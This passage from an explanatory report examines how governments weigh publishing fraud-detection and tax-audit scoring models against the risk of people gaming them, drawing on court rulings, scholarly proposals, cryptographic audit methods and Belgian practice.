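These rules take effect over several years. The Act's bans, including one on some forms of social scoring, have applied since 2 February 2025. Under the text adopted in 2024, the duties on listed high-risk systems start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Under either timetable, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner.

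### Who asked for evidence

| Body | Reason offered for secrecy | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Hague District Court | People would adjust their conduct | Safeguards to make up for the secrecy, but no proof of gaming |
| ICO | Any answer would help fraudsters | A reasoned argument, partly confidential |
| First-tier Tribunal | Any answer would help fraudsters | Evidence that disclosure would cause harm |
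| CJEU | Trade secrets and other people's data | That a court or authority see the material and weigh the interests |
| German Federal Court of Justice | Trade secrets | More than a general claim |

Only the British tribunal demanded evidence that disclosure would lead to gaming, and its case concerned a yes-or-no answer, where that claim was weakest. At the other extreme, section 6103(b)(2) leaves the judgement about DIF to the US Treasury Secretary.

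Judges have so far been stricter with credit bureaus than with governments. An Austrian credit firm has to show a court the formula it wants to keep secret, whereas the Dutch state withheld SyRI's risk model even from the judges. The state lost because the law lacked safeguards, not because it was wrong to predict that people would change their behaviour if they knew the model.

Courts could apply the same procedure to gaming. The agency would give the judges its model in confidence, and they would ask whether people can easily change each input and whether changing it would lead to a wrong decision. The agency could offer evidence of past manipulation, or estimates of how hard inputs are to manipulate, like those from Kenya. It might then be allowed to keep the weight on self-reported expenses secret but have to release the weight on age. If a tribunal is given only a general warning about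 fraudsters, it has to accept or reject the secrecy as a whole.

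## Disclosing some parts, or only to some people

An agency can publish only the harmless parts of a model, show the rest to an inspector or a court, or prove that it followed a rule without revealing the rule. It can also redesign the model so that less of it needs hiding. These options differ mostly in who can challenge the agency.

### Showing the rule to inspectors

In June 2026 Eli Talbert, a data scientist at US Special Operations Command writing in a personal capacity, argued in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* that regulators should often choose audit transparency over operational transparency. He would keep the working criteria from the people an algorithm scores if three conditions all hold:

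1. They have strong incentives to improve their results.
2. They have the technical capacity to work out how inputs affect decisions.
3. What the algorithm measures differs from the outcome it is meant to achieve.

Credit scores and search rankings meet all three, and both have created industries that raise scores and rankings without making borrowers more reliable or web pages more informative. Talbert adds that people can adapt faster than an institution can change its algorithm. That fits the IRS's Dependent Database, where some risk scores were more than 20 years old.

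Most tax and benefit scores probably meet the conditions too, at least for people with paid advisers. But the conditions don't cover whether people can change the inputs. Applying them to Rotterdam's model would have kept its use of age secret, although nobody can change their age to avoid a check. The test would work better with a fourth condition, that people can change the input, applied to each input separately.

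Under Talbert's plan, people would still learn that an algorithm was involved and the general categories of information it used, and they could challenge the decision. Regulators would see the design, the training data and the outcomes. Qualified researchers could study the details in secure facilities like those where the US Census Bureau lets them use restricted data. The Stanford study of race and tax audits suggests that such access can work, but only if the government grants it.

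Regulators might not enforce the rules, but Talbert argues that publication only shifts enforcement onto people who aren't accountable for outcomes. He thinks it would be better to strengthen auditors' powers, reporting duties and individuals' rights to challenge decisions. Sweden's experience partly supports him. The Swedish benefits agency was able to reject its supervisor's criticism of the parental benefit model, and a supervisor with the power to stop the model might have ended the dispute.

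But publicity mattered there too, and the journalists analyzed the results of past checks, which would help an evader little. Talbert would have institutions report significant disparities between groups to regulators but not to the public. The public might then never see such figures, and fear of gaming doesn't justify withholding them.

### Releasing a model in stages

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, worry more about the agency's own motives. An agency is supposed to act for the public, but it may also want to save effort or avoid criticism, and secrecy helps it do both. They would therefore require every agency to start by publishing an error profile, which shows how often the model wrongly harms and wrongly favours people in each group. It would also publish its data sources, how representative the data are, and what the model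 predicts. An agency that couldn't justify a suspicious gap in its error profile would have to disclose more, to everyone or to a narrower audience.

Cofone and Strandburg also use error rates to judge whether a fear of gaming is plausible. A very accurate model is usually hard to game because the facts it relies on take a lot of effort to fake. A charity that hires people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years will get few impostors even if it announces the rule. It would get many if it asked for only a single ten-hour stint. An exception is a gang's secret meeting place, which identifies members very accurately until the gang learns that the police are watching it. A very inaccurate model has little accuracy to lose. Gaming is therefore a serious concern mainly for models of middling accuracy, and they accept that keeping such a model secret is sometimes best.

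This works less well for models that pick a few cases out of many. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 tax returns are wrong and the agency can audit only 100. A perfect score would still miss 900 wrong returns, and a poor one that found only 20 would miss 980. Both miss at least 90 per cent of the wrong returns and lead to audits of fewer than 1 per cent of the honest taxpayers. The share of audits that find something distinguishes them, at 100 per cent for the perfect score and 20 per cent for the poor one. Cofone and Strandburg would also be suspicious of an agency that lets many undeserving people through and then says it fears gaming, but a tax agency will always let many through because it can't afford to audit them.

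An accurate error profile also requires good data. Cofone and Strandburg expect many agencies to calculate the profile from their training or test data. Rotterdam's training data were so unrepresentative that a profile based on them could have been badly wrong.

When the public can't see everything, somebody has to examine the rest on its behalf. Cofone and Strandburg suggest independent auditors, an expert agency, or a court that orders the parties to keep what they see confidential. They acknowledge that these intermediaries may have their own interests, and think it matters who pays the auditors. They think an expert government agency is best suited to overseeing private companies. The examiner also has to understand both statistics and the field in which the model is used.

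### Inputs that people can change

In their abstract, Cofone and Strandburg go further and claim that agencies can be made to disclose error rates, training-data characteristics and proxy features "without undermining innovation or enabling gaming". This is mostly right for error rates and training-data characteristics, although figures for a particular group may give evaders a hint if people can falsely claim to belong to it.

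For proxy features, the claim is too broad, and the rest of the article doesn't support it. Cofone and Strandburg repeat the conditions for gaming from their 2019 article, and the plumber's padded expenses meet all of them. They also suggest disclosing "only non-gameable elements" to the public in some cases, and their examples of what to publish first don't include the features.

The Indonesian census experiment suggests that naming a model's inputs can invite gaming even if the agency hides their weights, because asking about televisions made households less likely to report owning one. A list of inputs alone might be less useful to people who can't guess what the rule rewards, as in Kenya, though nobody tested this.

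Naming an input can also discourage honest people, as with income corrections in France. But hiding an input is pointless if everyone has already guessed that it counts, as with very large tax deductions. The case for secrecy is strongest when people can easily change an input and wouldn't have guessed that it counts. An agency could describe such inputs to the public in general terms and give inspectors the exact definitions. But a person contesting a check couldn't tell which fact to dispute from a description like "information about your household".

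### Proving that a sealed rule was followed

Someone chosen for an audit may suspect that an official singled her out. Publishing the formula wouldn't settle this, because the official could have ignored it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, describe a way to prove that an agency followed its rule without revealing the rule. Applied to the plumber's tax return, it would work like this:

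1. Before any returns arrive, the IRS turns its scoring program into a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, and publishes the code. This is like putting the program in a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the program from the code, and the IRS can't swap in a different program later without being caught.
2. When the IRS scores the plumber's return, it publishes two more codes, one for the data on the return and one for the result.
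3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which anyone can check with software. The proof shows that the program in the first envelope, applied to the data in the second, gives the result in the third. It reveals nothing else about them.
4. If the plumber goes to court, the judge can order the IRS to open the envelopes and can confirm that the contents match the codes.

Everyone can see that the same code for the program appears in every case, so the IRS must have scored everyone by the same rule. Because it sealed the rule in advance, it couldn't have tailored the rule to a particular person's return. If it chooses some returns at random, it must fix the random numbers in a way it can't control, for example by combining a number it has sealed with one from an outside body. Otherwise it could repeat the draw until it got the name it wanted.

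A rule can pass this test and still be unfair. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a consistently applied rule may still be bad policy. For example, a formula that added two points to every tax return from a poor neighbourhood would pass every time. The program behind most audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claims could also have passed, despite the racial gap in those audits.

An agency can also prove some facts about the rule itself, for example that changing a claimant's sex would not change her result. The rule could still use other inputs that stand in for sex, just as some inputs may stand in for nationality in Britain's advances model.

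The proof also covers only what the computer does. At the IRS, a human classifier may reject a high-scoring return, and nobody can commit to the classifier's judgement beforehand.

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) extends the idea to fairness with a method that counts the favourable outcomes in two groups and checks that the gap stays below a limit, without revealing who belongs to which group. Someone still has to decide which gap matters. Amsterdam could have truthfully certified that its first model's flags were wrong less often for non-Dutch applicants, even though the model treated them worse by other measures.

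Cost may be a smaller obstacle than it sounds. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) reports that an audit of demographic disparity on a set of images cost $108, or about 10 cents an image. But a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes another project that had so far handled only logistic regression and still needed to reduce its computing costs. A method with that limit would suit France's benefit score better than Rotterdam's model, which has 500 trees.

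Some proposals hide the model even from the auditor. In an example from *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), an auditor gets proof that a bank used its declared credit-risk model correctly but never sees the model's parameters. A bank may want this, but a tax agency has little reason to hide parameters from its own auditor. An auditor limited to such proofs would have missed the odd French variable about maintenance payments.

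*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) similarly warns that a cryptographic audit trail can help people contest a decision but doesn't ensure that the system avoids discrimination.

### Designing a model that needs less secrecy

An agency can make publication safer by relying on facts that somebody else reports. For *Balancing fraud analytics with legal requirements* (2022), Simonofski, Tombal and colleagues interviewed 21 people in 2020 who worked on detecting tax and social security fraud for the Belgian federal government. They learned that Belgian social security bodies compare records with each other before paying some benefits. If the records show earnings from work, for example, the computer can block unemployment benefit automatically. This rule can be public because claimants can't easily change another body's records. But it doesn't catch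 people who are paid in cash, and more cross-checking means less privacy. One body asked for claimants' IP addresses to find out who was abroad, but was refused because the request was disproportionate.

When only the person reports a fact, the agency can give that figure less weight, following the theory of manipulable data, or use cost-aware training for its trees. Both make the model somewhat less accurate if few people are gaming it.

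Random audits help because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, a tax evader can never be sure of escaping one. The agency can also use them to check whether people have started gaming the published rule. But if the IRS had replaced a tenth of its DIF audits in 2018 with random ones, it would have assessed roughly $59 million less tax that year and audited a larger number of honest people.

The agency can also replace a sharp cut-off with a gradually rising chance of an audit. Suppose it audits everyone who scores 5 or more. Someone with 5.1 points can avoid a certain audit by lowering her score by 0.2. If the chance of an audit instead rose steadily from zero at 3 points to 100 per cent at 7, the same change would reduce her chance only from 52.5 to 47.5 per cent. The agency would have to skip some high-scoring returns and audit some with lower scores. It would also have to explain why it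 treated two people with the same score differently. By using a sealed random number, it could at least show that nobody had fixed the draw.

A published rule goes out of date quickly if the model is refitted often. Belgium's customs model learns from inspectors' feedback and produces hundreds of updated selection rules every day, so a smuggler with yesterday's list might already be using outdated rules. Critics would have the same problem, because a constantly changing rule may be obsolete by the time anyone has analysed it, as Kroll and colleagues note. An agency could publish each version after a delay, but this would be safe only if the current version was different enough.

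### How Belgium controls access

Belgium relies mainly on controls inside the government. Before a data miner at the tax authority can use personal data for a project, the authority's president must approve a form stating the project's purpose. The head of the data miners checks every three months that the project is still relevant. Some other uses need approval from an Information Security Committee. When Simonofski and colleagues wrote, some of the committee's members also held positions in the administrations that needed its permission, and the European Commission had begun infringement proceedings against Belgium. The committee is the kind of weak intermediary that Cofone and Strandburg worry about.

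The tax officials said they used simple methods so they could explain why they suspected someone. About 80 per cent of the VAT cases they investigated came from data mining, as did about 20 per cent of the direct income tax cases. Simonofski and colleagues caution that the authorities publish too little for outsiders to confirm what the officials said about their methods.

The explanations often don't reach the people who were flagged. If an investigation finds no fraud, the person never learns that the software flagged her, so an error in her records could get her flagged again. Officials do pass their findings back to the data miners, which should weed out some false signals. In tax cases, even people under suspicion rarely ask why they were flagged and care more about how the authority calculated the bill. The social security officials found it hard to explain their models without helping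 fraudsters adapt. But after an investigation that finds no fraud, they could tell the person that a model selected her and which record caused it. That would reveal far less than publishing the rule, and it would let her correct the record.

### What each kind of disclosure provides

In the table, "inspector" means any outside body with the power to examine the model, and "evader" means someone who wants to avoid a justified check.

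| What the agency discloses | To whom | Person contesting a check | Inspector | Evader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and error rates | Public | Evidence of unfairness to a group, but no reason for her own check | Help from outsiders in spotting problems | Little, unless people can falsely join a low-risk group |
| Target and error rates | Inspector only | Nothing, unless the inspector acts | Signs of where to look | Nothing |
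| Inputs people can't easily change | Public | Grounds to object to an input | Outside criticism of the choice | Almost nothing |
| Inputs people can easily change | Public | Which entries to document or correct | Outside criticism of the choice | What to change, if the direction is obvious |
| Reasons for one person's score | That person | Specific facts to dispute | Complaints that may reveal wider errors | A few clues, and more for an adviser with many clients |
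| Weights and any cut-off | Public | The means to recalculate her score | Many more people testing the model | The cheapest change that works |
| Weights and any cut-off | Court hearing her case | A judge or expert who can test her score | Only what the judgment reveals | Little, if the court keeps them confidential |
| Weights and any cut-off | Inspector only | Only what the inspector tells her | The means to test the whole model | Nothing, unless they leak |
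| Sealed rule with a proof | Public | Assurance that the computer treated her like everyone else, but no reasons | Assurance that the rule it examined is the one in use | Nothing |
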